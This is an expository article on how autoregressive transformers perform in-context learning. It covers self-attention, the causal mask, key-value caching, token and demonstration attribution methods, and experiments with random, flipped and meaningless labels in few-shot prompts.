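# Explaining in-context learning in autoregressive transformer language models

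## What is in-context learning, and what can each part of a prompt see?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The prompt typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, followed by one unsolved case. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on thousands of examples of the new task. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, so anything it learned from the examples had to come from processing the prompt.

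Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning" broadly, for plain instructions as well as examples. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that later theoretical work narrowed the term to transformers (the dominant type of language model) trained to predict the next piece of text. For an explanation at the level of whole examples, the relevant sense is learning from worked examples.

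A short prompt is enough to show the parts:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Peru →
```

Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, a worked example with an input x and an output y. The last line is the query, an input whose output the model must supply. The prompt is P = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x_query), and the expected answer is "Lima".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From the sequence so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In autoregressive generation, the software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Only the line breaks and arrows mark off the demonstrations, and they are tokens like any others. The person who wrote the prompt divided it into demonstrations,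 and whether the model's computation follows that division is an open question.

### How one token uses another

The vector for "Tokyo" starts out the same in every prompt, up to its position. It picks up information about its surroundings through self-attention, the central operation of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each token the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors. The query vector stands for what this token is looking for, the key for what it offers to others as a match, and the value for the content it passes on if they match. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt. The clash of names is unfortunate but standard.)

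To update token t, the model goes through these steps:

1. It takes the dot product of t's query vector with the key of each token s, which gives a single number, larger when the two vectors point the same way. It divides this by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large: score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d.
2. It applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that sum to one.
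3. It adds up the values of the tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the arrow after "Peru" scores 2 with "Paris", 2 with "Tokyo" and 0 with "Peru", and ignore the other tokens. The weights are then about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the arrow's update consists mostly of content from the two capitals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a memory addressed by content, where the weights select the matching addresses and the output is an average of what those addresses hold.

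A transformer runs many such operations, called heads, side by side in each layer, and stacks the layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each. Because the layers are stacked, a token in layer 2 attends to vectors that layer 1 has already mixed. The arrow can therefore get information about "France" by attending to "Paris", without attending to "France" itself.

The three steps do not use word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding to each token's starting vector. This encoding is a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position. In most current language models, the causal mask also provides information about order.

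### The causal mask

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Training requires it because the model is given the complete text and predicts every token in parallel. Without the mask, the position that should predict "Paris" could copy it from the next position. The model applies the mask by adding a term M to each score, with M = 0 where s ≤ t and M = −∞ where s > t. Since e to the power −∞ is zero, later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. A model that applies this mask to the whole sequence is called a causal language model, and its architecture is called "decoder-only".

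For the example prompt, the mask has this effect:

| Tokens in this part | can use France → Paris | can use Japan → Tokyo | can use Peru → |
|---|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | only up to the current token | no | no |
| Japan → Tokyo | yes | only up to the current token | no |
| Peru → | yes | yes | only up to the current token |

So the model can use the first demonstration when processing the second, but not the reverse. The same limit applies within each demonstration. The vector for "France" contains no information from the "Paris" that follows it, so only the vectors for "Paris" and later tokens can combine information from both halves of the pair.

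A prefix language model lets all prompt tokens attend to one another, while the tokens it generates attend only backwards. Every "no" in the table becomes a "yes". *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) expresses the difference as a change in the upper limit of a sum. Position j gathers information from positions 1 to j in a causal model, and from positions 1 to max(j, n′) in a prefix model, where n′ is the length of the prefix. In that paper's set-up, the prefix contains the demonstrations but not the query, so the demonstrations can attend to each other but not to the query. Some experiments favour the prefix arrangement, including those in *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), but causal attention remains the standard for autoregressive models, according to *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026).

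The mask seems to affect the answer a good deal, even though the final arrow can attend to the entire prompt. The last token can read the vectors that earlier tokens already have but cannot revise them, so the answer may depend on what those earlier tokens could attend to. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) supports this, though it tests multiple-choice questions about a passage and not demonstrations. In 21 decoder-only models, with the passage placed before the answer options, Ok and Lee blocked attention from the options to the passage and left every other connection alone. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. Some of that drop may come from running the models under a mask they were not trained with, but accuracy also fell by 14.7 points when the passage was simply moved to the end.

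### Why earlier text stays fixed

In the first layer, the keys and values of "Paris" depend only on that token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from tokens up to and including "Paris", so the keys and values in the second layer depend only on that text, and the same is true of every later layer. Adding "Japan → Tokyo" afterwards therefore changes none of them.

This makes it possible to store the keys and values of all text processed so far in a key-value cache. At each new token, the model computes only that token's vectors and reads the rest from the cache. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) saved the cache for a document, loaded it again and let a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, continue. All 24 generated tokens matched those of a run from scratch. Commercial services also reuse caches across requests, often for a fixed block of demonstrations, but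 two requests can share stored entries only where their text is identical from the first token (*Mirage*, 2026).

Under that condition, the stored entries for "France → Paris" remain correct if someone deletes the later demonstration, "Japan → Tokyo", from the prompt. If someone deletes "France → Paris" instead, the model has to recompute every later entry, because the entries for "Japan → Tokyo" depend on it. Processing the two demonstrations separately and joining the results would not give an exact result either because, as Zhang explains, the second fragment would never have attended to the first.

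Autoregressive generation does not strictly require the representations of earlier tokens to stay fixed. In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a variant that updates the keys of earlier tokens as the text grows, using only the text that exists so far. In practice, masked later tokens can also slightly affect earlier outputs. Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, use the term prefix invariance for the requirement that if two inputs agree up to position t, their outputs up to t must agree as well. They found that one 8-bit number format breaks this property because groups of 32 neighbouring tokens share a scaling factor, so a masked later token can change how the hardware rounds an earlier one. With long inputs to a Qwen3 model, the top prediction from the full text differed from the prediction from the earlier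 text alone in 0.416% of cases, against 0.015% in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This difference is negligible for most purposes, but an experimenter measuring very small effects of single demonstrations would want to know which format the model ran in.

### The probability of an answer

Most methods of explanation need a number to explain, and the usual choice is the probability that the model gives to an answer. An answer may take several tokens, a₁ to aₘ. Its probability is then a product:

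p(a | P) = p(a₁ | P) × p(a₂ | P, a₁) × … × p(aₘ | P, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

If the software splits "Lima" into "Li" and "ma", and the model gives "Li" a probability of 0.90 after the prompt and "ma" a probability of 0.99 after the prompt plus "Li", the answer has a probability of 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. Researchers often use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

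The second factor is high largely because the model has already produced "Li", and the demonstrations contribute little to it. This hardly matters for a one-word answer, but in a longer answer each new token adds to the context on which the next one depends.

### What an explanation may claim

Suppose the model answers "Lima" and someone asks why. One kind of answer identifies the demonstrations that mattered. For example, the probability of "Lima" might fall sharply when "Japan → Tokyo" is removed from the prompt but barely change when "France → Paris" is removed.

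Paris, Tokyo and Lima are each both the capital and the largest city of their country, so the answer "Lima" does not show whether the model is naming capitals or largest cities. A query of "Turkey" would separate the two tasks, since its capital is Ankara and its largest city is Istanbul. In either case, the demonstrations do not contain the fact about Peru. That fact has to come from the weights, and the prompt at most specifies the question.

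The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning among the proposed explanations of how a model turns demonstrations into an answer. Such claims usually rest on comparing the model with a known algorithm. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on the same demonstrations that they gave to three language models. On average, the models behaved more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by its most similar examples, than like logistic regression trained by gradient descent. When the demonstrations had little relevance to the query, this similarity broke down and the language models outperformed the classifiers, probably because they could use knowledge already stored in their weights. Similar outputs are fairly weak evidence of a shared process,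 since different algorithms can agree on most inputs.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A correct list of influential demonstrations is compatible with either task in the Peru prompt and with any of the processes in the textbook's list.

### Faithfulness, and the trouble with sets

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need one. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

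Faithfulness is harder to test than to define because researchers can't inspect the model's process directly and must rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, in part because the proxies' results vary across tasks and models. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require that the scores predict the effect of intervening on the input, and that the intervention produce the kind of input the model was trained on. Removing whole demonstrations probably meets the second condition better than removing single tokens, because a prompt with one fewer example is still an ordinary prompt, whereas a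 prompt with a word blanked out may not be.

Order causes trouble for the first condition. Many methods and some theory treat the demonstrations as a set. For example, *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) represents the examples as an empirical measure, which records which examples occur and how often, but not their order. This simplification is reasonable for studying how error depends on the number of tasks and examples. It is riskier for explaining one particular answer, because a function of the set {France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo} has a single value, while a causal model may give "Lima" a different probability for each order. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders. A method built on sets must either fix one order, so its scores mix the content of a demonstration with its position, or average over many, so its scores may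 not describe any prompt that anyone ran.

It is also hard to divide credit for an answer among the parts of a prompt. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many scoring methods assume different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they don't endorse. The causal mask is one reason for caution about this assumption. "France → Paris" can affect the answer directly, through the final arrow's attention to it, and indirectly, by changing the vectors of "Japan → Tokyo". If the two lines are swapped, "Japan → Tokyo" can change the vectors of "France → Paris" instead. How much this distorts a set-based explanation depends on how much order changes the model's answers, and Ok and Lee cite earlier work in which reordering the demonstrations changed accuracy dramatically.

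## Can token scores show which example taught the model the task?

Token attribution gives each token in the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers first used it on models trained for a single task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so the only question was which words drove the verdict. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?*, point out that a prompt with demonstrations adds a second question, because the model also has to work out what the task is. A longer version of the capitals prompt shows the problem:

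```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Turkey → Ankara
Australia →
```

The first two demonstrations fit both the capital rule and the largest-city rule. Only "Turkey → Ankara" distinguishes the two, because Ankara is Turkey's capital but not its largest city. If the model answers "Canberra" rather than "Sydney", we expect a good method to give "Turkey → Ankara" the highest score.

### How the methods score a token

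Several common methods use gradients. Each token i enters the model as a vector xᵢ. The gradient of the answer's probability q with respect to xᵢ contains one slope for each component k, which is the rate at which q changes when that component changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every token, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes and ignores their signs:

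GN(i) = Σₖ |∂q/∂xᵢₖ|

Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the component itself:

I×G(i) = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂q/∂xᵢₖ

Input times gradient is roughly how much q would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero while the slopes stayed the same. For a token with the vector (2, −1) and the slopes (0.1, 0.3), the gradient norm is 0.4, while input times gradient gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. So the gradient norm rates the token as fairly important, while input times gradient rates it as slightly harmful to the answer.

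Slopes can mislead where the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises in step with a single input x until both reach 1, then stays at 1, and the actual input is 2. The slope there is zero, so both methods give a score of zero to the only input there is. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a straight path from an uninformative baseline X′ to the real input X:

IG(i) = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂q(X′ + α(X − X′))/∂xᵢₖ dα

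Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. The score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

That match holds in general, because the scores sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), which applied the method to question-answering systems, lists this property first among the method's guarantees. Inputs that play symmetric roles also get equal scores. However, the scores depend on the baseline, and Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls choosing one a critical challenge. For language models, the usual baseline is a vector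 of zeros for every token, which does not correspond to any text.

Attention weights require the least extra computation, since the model already calculates them. But each weight belongs to a single head in a single layer, and earlier layers have already mixed the tokens, so a large weight on "Ankara" may not reflect the content of that word. The gradient methods are better in principle, because the slope for an input vector accounts for every route from that token to the answer, including those through later demonstrations.

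Any of these scores can also be made contrastive by explaining q(Canberra) − q(Sydney) instead of q(Canberra) alone. This removes the credit for anything that raises both answers, such as cues that the next word should be a city.

### From tokens to demonstrations

Researchers usually score a demonstration by adding up the scores of its tokens. Ye and colleagues do this. *TracLLM* (2025) does the same with gradient norms to score whole passages in long prompts, but reports that the gradients can be very noisy there and that the method performed poorly.

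Summing token scores over each demonstration is a convention, and it affects the methods differently. Gradient norms are never negative, so a longer demonstration tends to get a higher total because it has more tokens. Input times gradient and integrated gradients can be positive or negative, so strong effects in opposite directions can cancel and leave a demonstration with a total near zero. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of prompts that contain many separate cases to process, avoids this cancellation by taking the magnitude of input times gradient before aggregating. It treats the resulting profile as descriptive rather than causal evidence, which seems appropriate for a total of this kind.

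### A test with one decisive demonstration

In ordinary prompts nobody knows which demonstration taught the model the task, so there is nothing to check the scores against. Ye and colleagues therefore built prompts where the answer is known by design. All demonstrations but one fit two rules, and the remaining one fits only the correct rule. (The work appeared in 2025 under the title *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025).) There are five such tasks:

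| Task | Ambiguous demonstration | Decisive input | Two candidate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | a a b a → b | k i k k | copy the third letter, or the odd one out |
| Add-or-multiply | aa → aaaa | vvv | add two letters, or double them |
| Verb-object | "like" + city → True | "like" + animal | True for "like", or True for cities |
| Tense-article | "The" + "-ing" verb → True | "A" + "-ing" verb | True for "-ing", or True for "The" |
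| Pos-title | adjective, in title case → True | adjective, not in title case | True for adjectives, or True for title case |

In add-or-multiply, for example, the decisive demonstration is "vvv → vvvvv" when the rule is to add two and "vvv → vvvvvv" when the rule is to double. A sixth task, associative recall, has no ambiguity. The prompt pairs keys with values, the query repeats one key, and the right demonstration is the one containing that key.

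Each task had 200 questions. Each of the two rules was correct for half of them, and the decisive demonstration appeared at a random position. The models were Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), and a later version of the experiments added Mistral-7B. Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on each task so that they could do it. Accuracy was then above 94% for every model and task except Gemma 2 9B on linear-or-distinct, where it was 85.5%. Fine-tuning makes this a slightly unusual case of in-context learning, but the unmodified models showed similar patterns, with lower scores on the last three tasks in the table.

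The measure was attribution accuracy, which is, of the questions that the model answered correctly, the share for which the decisive demonstration got the highest score. With ten demonstrations, guessing gives 10%.

Gradient norm was the best gradient method on most tasks, especially when the decisive demonstration only had to be among the top two. Integrated gradients, the most elaborate gradient method, was the least accurate of them on all six tasks. Gradient norm and input erasure, which scores a demonstration by blocking the model's attention to it, also often beat attention weights. Edit distance, which doesn't use the model and picks the demonstration whose text is most similar to the query and its answer, did fairly well, though gradient norm often beat it. Every method did poorly on verb-object, tense-article and pos-title.

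Ye and colleagues suggest why integrated gradients performed poorly. The path from the baseline to a single word in a review, such as "excellent", might pass near "okay" and "good", so the intermediate points still mean something. But the path to a whole prompt runs through half-faded demonstrations that may not specify the same task, or any task, and the method averages gradients over all of them. One could keep the query intact and fade only the demonstrations, as *Did the Model Understand the Question?* kept the image or passage fixed and emptied only the question, but the demonstrations would still pass through the same meaningless states.

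The method's main advantage may also matter less here. With only two possible answers, the levelling-off of the final probability multiplies every token's slope by the same factor, q(1 − q), so it doesn't change which demonstration ranks first. Levelling-off deeper inside the network could still change the ranking. Input times gradient depends on the length of each token's starting vector, which Ye and colleagues point out mostly reflects things like word frequency that have little to do with the rule.

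### What the models did without the decisive demonstration

Erasure should have been close to perfect, since the task can't be determined without the decisive demonstration. For the smallest Gemma, it reached 92.2% on add-or-multiply but only 56.0% on linear-or-distinct and 50% to 51% on the other three ambiguous tasks.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues tested the model with the decisive demonstration deleted. On linear-or-distinct, it got 98.0% of the questions right when the correct rule was "copy the third letter", and 0.5% when the correct rule was "pick the odd one out", so it was copying the third letter by default. This default was correct on about half the questions, and there erasing the decisive demonstration didn't change the answer. If erasure guesses among the ten demonstrations on that half and always succeeds on the other, it should score 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 100% = 55%, which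 is close to its actual score. On add-or-multiply the default was much weaker (34.5% against 65.5%), and erasure worked well.

A demonstration can settle the rule for a careful reader yet make no difference to a model that would have followed that rule anyway. If a method gives such a demonstration a low score, the test counts an error, even though the score may accurately reflect what affected the output. But the score may also be wrong, because the model could have used the demonstration without needing it.

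### Larger models, longer prompts and written reasoning

The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which demonstration was most helpful, with the correct answer supplied, tended to work better on larger models, especially on the linear-or-distinct and associative recall tasks.

The number of demonstrations had the reverse effect. Ye and colleagues compared prompts with 10, 50 and 100 demonstrations on the smallest Gemma. The gradient methods did as well or better with more demonstrations, even though the chance of guessing correctly fell from 10% to 1%. The model's own choices got steadily worse. So gradients looked best with a small model and a long prompt, which is not how most people use language models now. The trend with size was measured only on models of up to 27 billion weights, and computing demands make it hard to test on larger ones. Ye and colleagues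 could not run the methods on a 70-billion-weight model, and *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, omitted integrated gradients for models of 7 billion weights or more because of memory limits.

Ye and colleagues also let an instruction-trained version of the largest Gemma write out its reasoning on add-or-multiply before answering. They then scored the ten demonstrations for the final answer alone:

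| Method | Decisive demonstration ranked first | Ranked in the top two | Share of score on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Guessing would rank the decisive demonstration first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time, so none of the methods did much better than chance at ranking it first. Gradient norm did much better than chance only at placing it in the top two. The methods also gave different estimates of how much the reasoning contributed to the answer. When Ye and colleagues scored each part of the text by its highest-scoring token instead of the sum of its token scores, the share that integrated gradients attributed to the reasoning dropped from 42.9% to 7.5%. The same change did not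 alter the overall pattern in the main experiments.

### A favourable result for integrated gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues reach a much more positive conclusion in a 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that the method's scores "reliably capture the influence of individual examples on model predictions". They also find that later demonstrations generally get higher scores, and that methods without gradients show a consistent bias.

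Datta and colleagues test whether the scores track each demonstration's influence on the prediction, while Ye and colleagues test whether the demonstration that determines the rule gets the highest score. In the capitals prompt, a model that names capitals by default would barely need "Turkey → Ankara". A low score for that line would accurately reflect its small influence but fail Ye and colleagues' test.

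Position could also help explain why the results differ. If later demonstrations influence the answer more, faithful scores should rise towards the end of the prompt, which would lower accuracy in a test that places the decisive demonstration at random. Ye and colleagues found that on certain tasks, every attribution method except input times gradient favoured demonstrations at the beginning or the end. This pattern could be a flaw in the scores or a fact about the model. To tell which, one would have to test whether moving a demonstration changes its actual effect, because the scores alone can't show that.

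Still, this does not fully account for the poor result of integrated gradients, because gradient norm did better on the same questions, with the same defaults and positions. The models also got nearly all the questions right wherever the decisive demonstration was placed, so that demonstration must have had a large influence on the half of the questions where the default was wrong. It would be useful to measure integrated gradients on that half alone. If it failed there too, the favourable finding would hold for influence in ordinary prompts but not for working out a rule. For now, the claim that integrated gradients is generally faithful looks too broad.

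### Scores on labels, arrows and line breaks

A demonstration also contains tokens that have no subject matter, such as the arrow in "France → Paris" or the words "Article:" and "Answer:" in a news classification prompt. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these tokens matter. The study sorted tokens into template tokens (the repeated frame), stopwords (punctuation and words like "and") and content tokens (the rest of the input text). The model processed the full prompt of four demonstrations as usual, but the query could attend only to the chosen token types, the instruction and the demonstrations' answers.

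On a four-way news classification task, Llama 2 7B was 85.0% accurate when the query could attend to content, stopword and template tokens. Accuracy was 82.4% when the query could not attend to content tokens, and 81.1% when it could attend only to template tokens. When it could attend only to content tokens, accuracy fell to 0.9%. Guessing among the four categories would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing category names at all. Part of the effect therefore concerns the form of the answer rather than knowledge of the task.

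The content tokens still matter, but indirectly. Bai and colleagues also deleted them from the prompt, so that no other token could pick up information from them. A 7-billion-parameter Llama then averaged 54.9% accuracy, compared with 72.8% when the model processed the content but the query could not attend to it. Across the four models they compared, the gap ranged from 5.5 to 17.9 percentage points. Apparently the template and stopword tokens collect information from the text before them, and the query gets it by attending to those tokens.

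The template's wording and its repetition across demonstrations also contributed to accuracy. Replacing the template with random strings, the same ones in every demonstration, lowered the average accuracy of a 33-billion-parameter Llama model from 81.6% to 68.2%, and using different strings each time lowered it to 64.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell much further, from 74.8% to 15.5% with the same strings and 11.6% with different ones.

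A high attention weight on an arrow is therefore hard to interpret. The arrow is the same in every demonstration, and the information that reaches the query from it may be the format, the content of that line, or something from an earlier line. Summing the scores within a demonstration credits the arrow's score to the line it appears in, but the information may have come from another line. Gradients trace content back to the word it came from, so this problem affects them less. But gradient scores also include credit for format, and the total doesn't separate that from credit for the rule.

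### Rules that need more than one demonstration

Even perfect scores would not show whether a rule depends on several demonstrations together. Let a and b be the strengths of two demonstrations, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. In one model, the probability of the answer is a × b, so neither demonstration has any effect without the other. In a second model, it is (a + b)/2, so each contributes half independently. With both present and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each demonstration ½ in both models. Input times gradient gives 1 and 1 in the first model and ½ and ½ in the second, so it also scores the two demonstrations equally within each model. The scores don't show which model needs both demonstrations. Finding out requires removing the demonstrations separately and together, as removal-based scores do.

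Ye and colleagues' tasks have this structure. In verb-object, the decisive demonstration might be "like dogs → True". By itself, it fits both "True for 'like'" and "True for animals". It identifies the rule only because another line, such as "love cats → False", rules out animals. No other line provides the same evidence as "like dogs → True", whereas the ambiguous lines duplicate one another. If the prompt contained a second line of the decisive kind, deleting either one would leave the rule just as clear.

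A high score for one demonstration is therefore decent evidence that the answer is sensitive to that line. Models do rely on some demonstrations more than others, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that they focus more on clear ones when others are ambiguous. But the score doesn't show what rule the model took from the line. A reader who sees "Turkey → Ankara" highlighted will probably fill in the rule "capitals" without noticing, and feel that the highlight explained the answer. *ICE* gives a reason to distrust that feeling, because it found no correlation across three models between how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched the words that people had picked out as reasons.

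## What do altered demonstrations show about what the model has learned?

A high score for one demonstration doesn't show which rule the model took from it. Behavioural tests approach this question by changing one property of the demonstrations, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the output changes. Researchers can also remove or reorder demonstrations, but the tests here alter what the demonstrations contain. Suppose a prompt for judging film reviews includes the line "A warm, funny film → positive". Five changes are common:

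| Change | The line becomes | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A warm, funny film → positive or negative, by coin toss | removes the link between reviews and labels |
| Flipped labels | A warm, funny film → negative | reverses the link consistently |
| Meaningless labels | A warm, funny film → foo | keeps the link but removes the label's meaning |
| Altered text | The ferry leaves at nine → positive | removes the kind of text the task is about |
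| Altered format | A warm, funny film | removes the pairing of text and label |

Random labels should ruin the model's answers if it infers the task from the link between reviews and labels, but they should do little harm if the demonstrations only indicate which familiar task to do.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six decoder-only language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used each model with two methods, direct and channel, and counted the combinations as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the query. The channel method puts each label before its input and picks the label that makes the query's text most probable. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, whose labels were either correct or drawn at random from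 the task's label set.

Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even prompts with only wrong labels beat prompts with no demonstrations, although GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification.

Some of the other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method but only 0 to 2 with the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce the label. When the labels or the texts were dropped, the models did about as badly as they did with no demonstrations, or worse.

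Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, while the link between text and label comes from training. Under a strict definition of learning, which requires a model to pick up that link from the prompt, their models did not learn new tasks.

The evidence for this was weaker than the headline result made it appear. In a task with two labels, about half of random labels are correct by chance. Some effects were also much larger than the averages, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. The two largest models were tested on only six datasets.

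*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the test and reached the opposite conclusion, partly because it measured probabilities as well as accuracy. For example, if there are two possible answers and random labels lower the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6, the model is still right, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the log probability of the correct answer falls from −0.11 to −0.51.

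They also measured every prompt length in a single run. Because of the causal mask, the model predicts each demonstration's label from the earlier text alone, so one pass through a long prompt gives a prediction after zero demonstrations, one, two and so on.

For the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on film reviews, 0.80 on news topics and 0.04 on one test of paraphrases. A drop of 0.51 means the correct answer was typically about 1.7 times as probable with correct labels. On the tasks where smaller models could beat guessing, they also nearly always did worse with random labels. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found little effect because it measured only accuracy, used at most 16 demonstrations, included just one model above 20 billion weights and probably used some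 tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

The most convincing test used private messages between two of the researchers. Each model had to identify who wrote each message, which it could not have learned in training. All but one of the models did better than chance. Success on this task requires a model to learn something from the example pairs of messages and senders, whereas a drop in confidence under random labels might only mean that the model detected that the labels were noisy.

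Random labels also leave every label word in the prompt, which seems to matter a lot. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often. The models may still have been reasoning sensibly, since eight lines ending in "cat" are decent evidence that the answer is always "cat". In another version, the labels were a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models assigned those five words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and "dog" less than 0.2%. The models apparently treat the demonstrated labels as the list of permitted answers, which fits what Min and colleagues found about the label set.

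### Flipped labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, are consistent evidence for a different rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers against the true labels. They used six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. A model that was 80% accurate before the flip would score 20% if it reversed every answer to follow the flipped labels.

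Flipping the labels in the demonstrations lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models, from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels on 77.5% of queries. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. Instruction training also made models better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels. It seems to strengthen both their reliance on the ordinary meanings of label words and their ability to learn new ones, but the first effect is larger.

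Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training and that small models ignore flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their tests, models followed flipped labels more often than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and longer prompts eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has responded to the flipped labels without adopting the flipped rule.

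More recent work on small models has the same problem. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. With eight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate on film reviews when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar's main evidence that such models cannot flip their labels is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But the rate has to be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible. The accuracies support only the weaker claim that the model followed the flipped labels about half the time after eight demonstrations. Accuracy with flipped labels was still falling as the number of demonstrations rose, so the test may have stopped too early.

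*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models sorted political texts into categories, using written definitions and the labelled demonstrations most similar to each query. The researchers then gave every definition a different category's name. When the demonstrations kept their original labels, Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, scored only 0.021 to 0.025 out of 1 under the new naming scheme. (The score, weighted F1, combines how many of a category's texts the model finds with how often it is right when it names that category.) When the researchers changed only the labels on the same demonstrations to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. So a small model can go against the ordinary meaning of label words when the prompt contains closely matched demonstrations and definitions that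 agree with them. Whether a model can flip its labels depends on the whole prompt as well as on the model's size.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide the ability in two. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the labels, then applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the pairs. If a model only recognises tasks, then who is paired with whom makes no difference:

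p(y | x_query, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x_query, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The right side depends only on which inputs and labels occur, whereas the left side also depends on how they are paired. In the capitals prompt, such a model would give "Lima" the same probability after "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris" as after the correct pairs, because the prompt still contains the same two countries and capitals.

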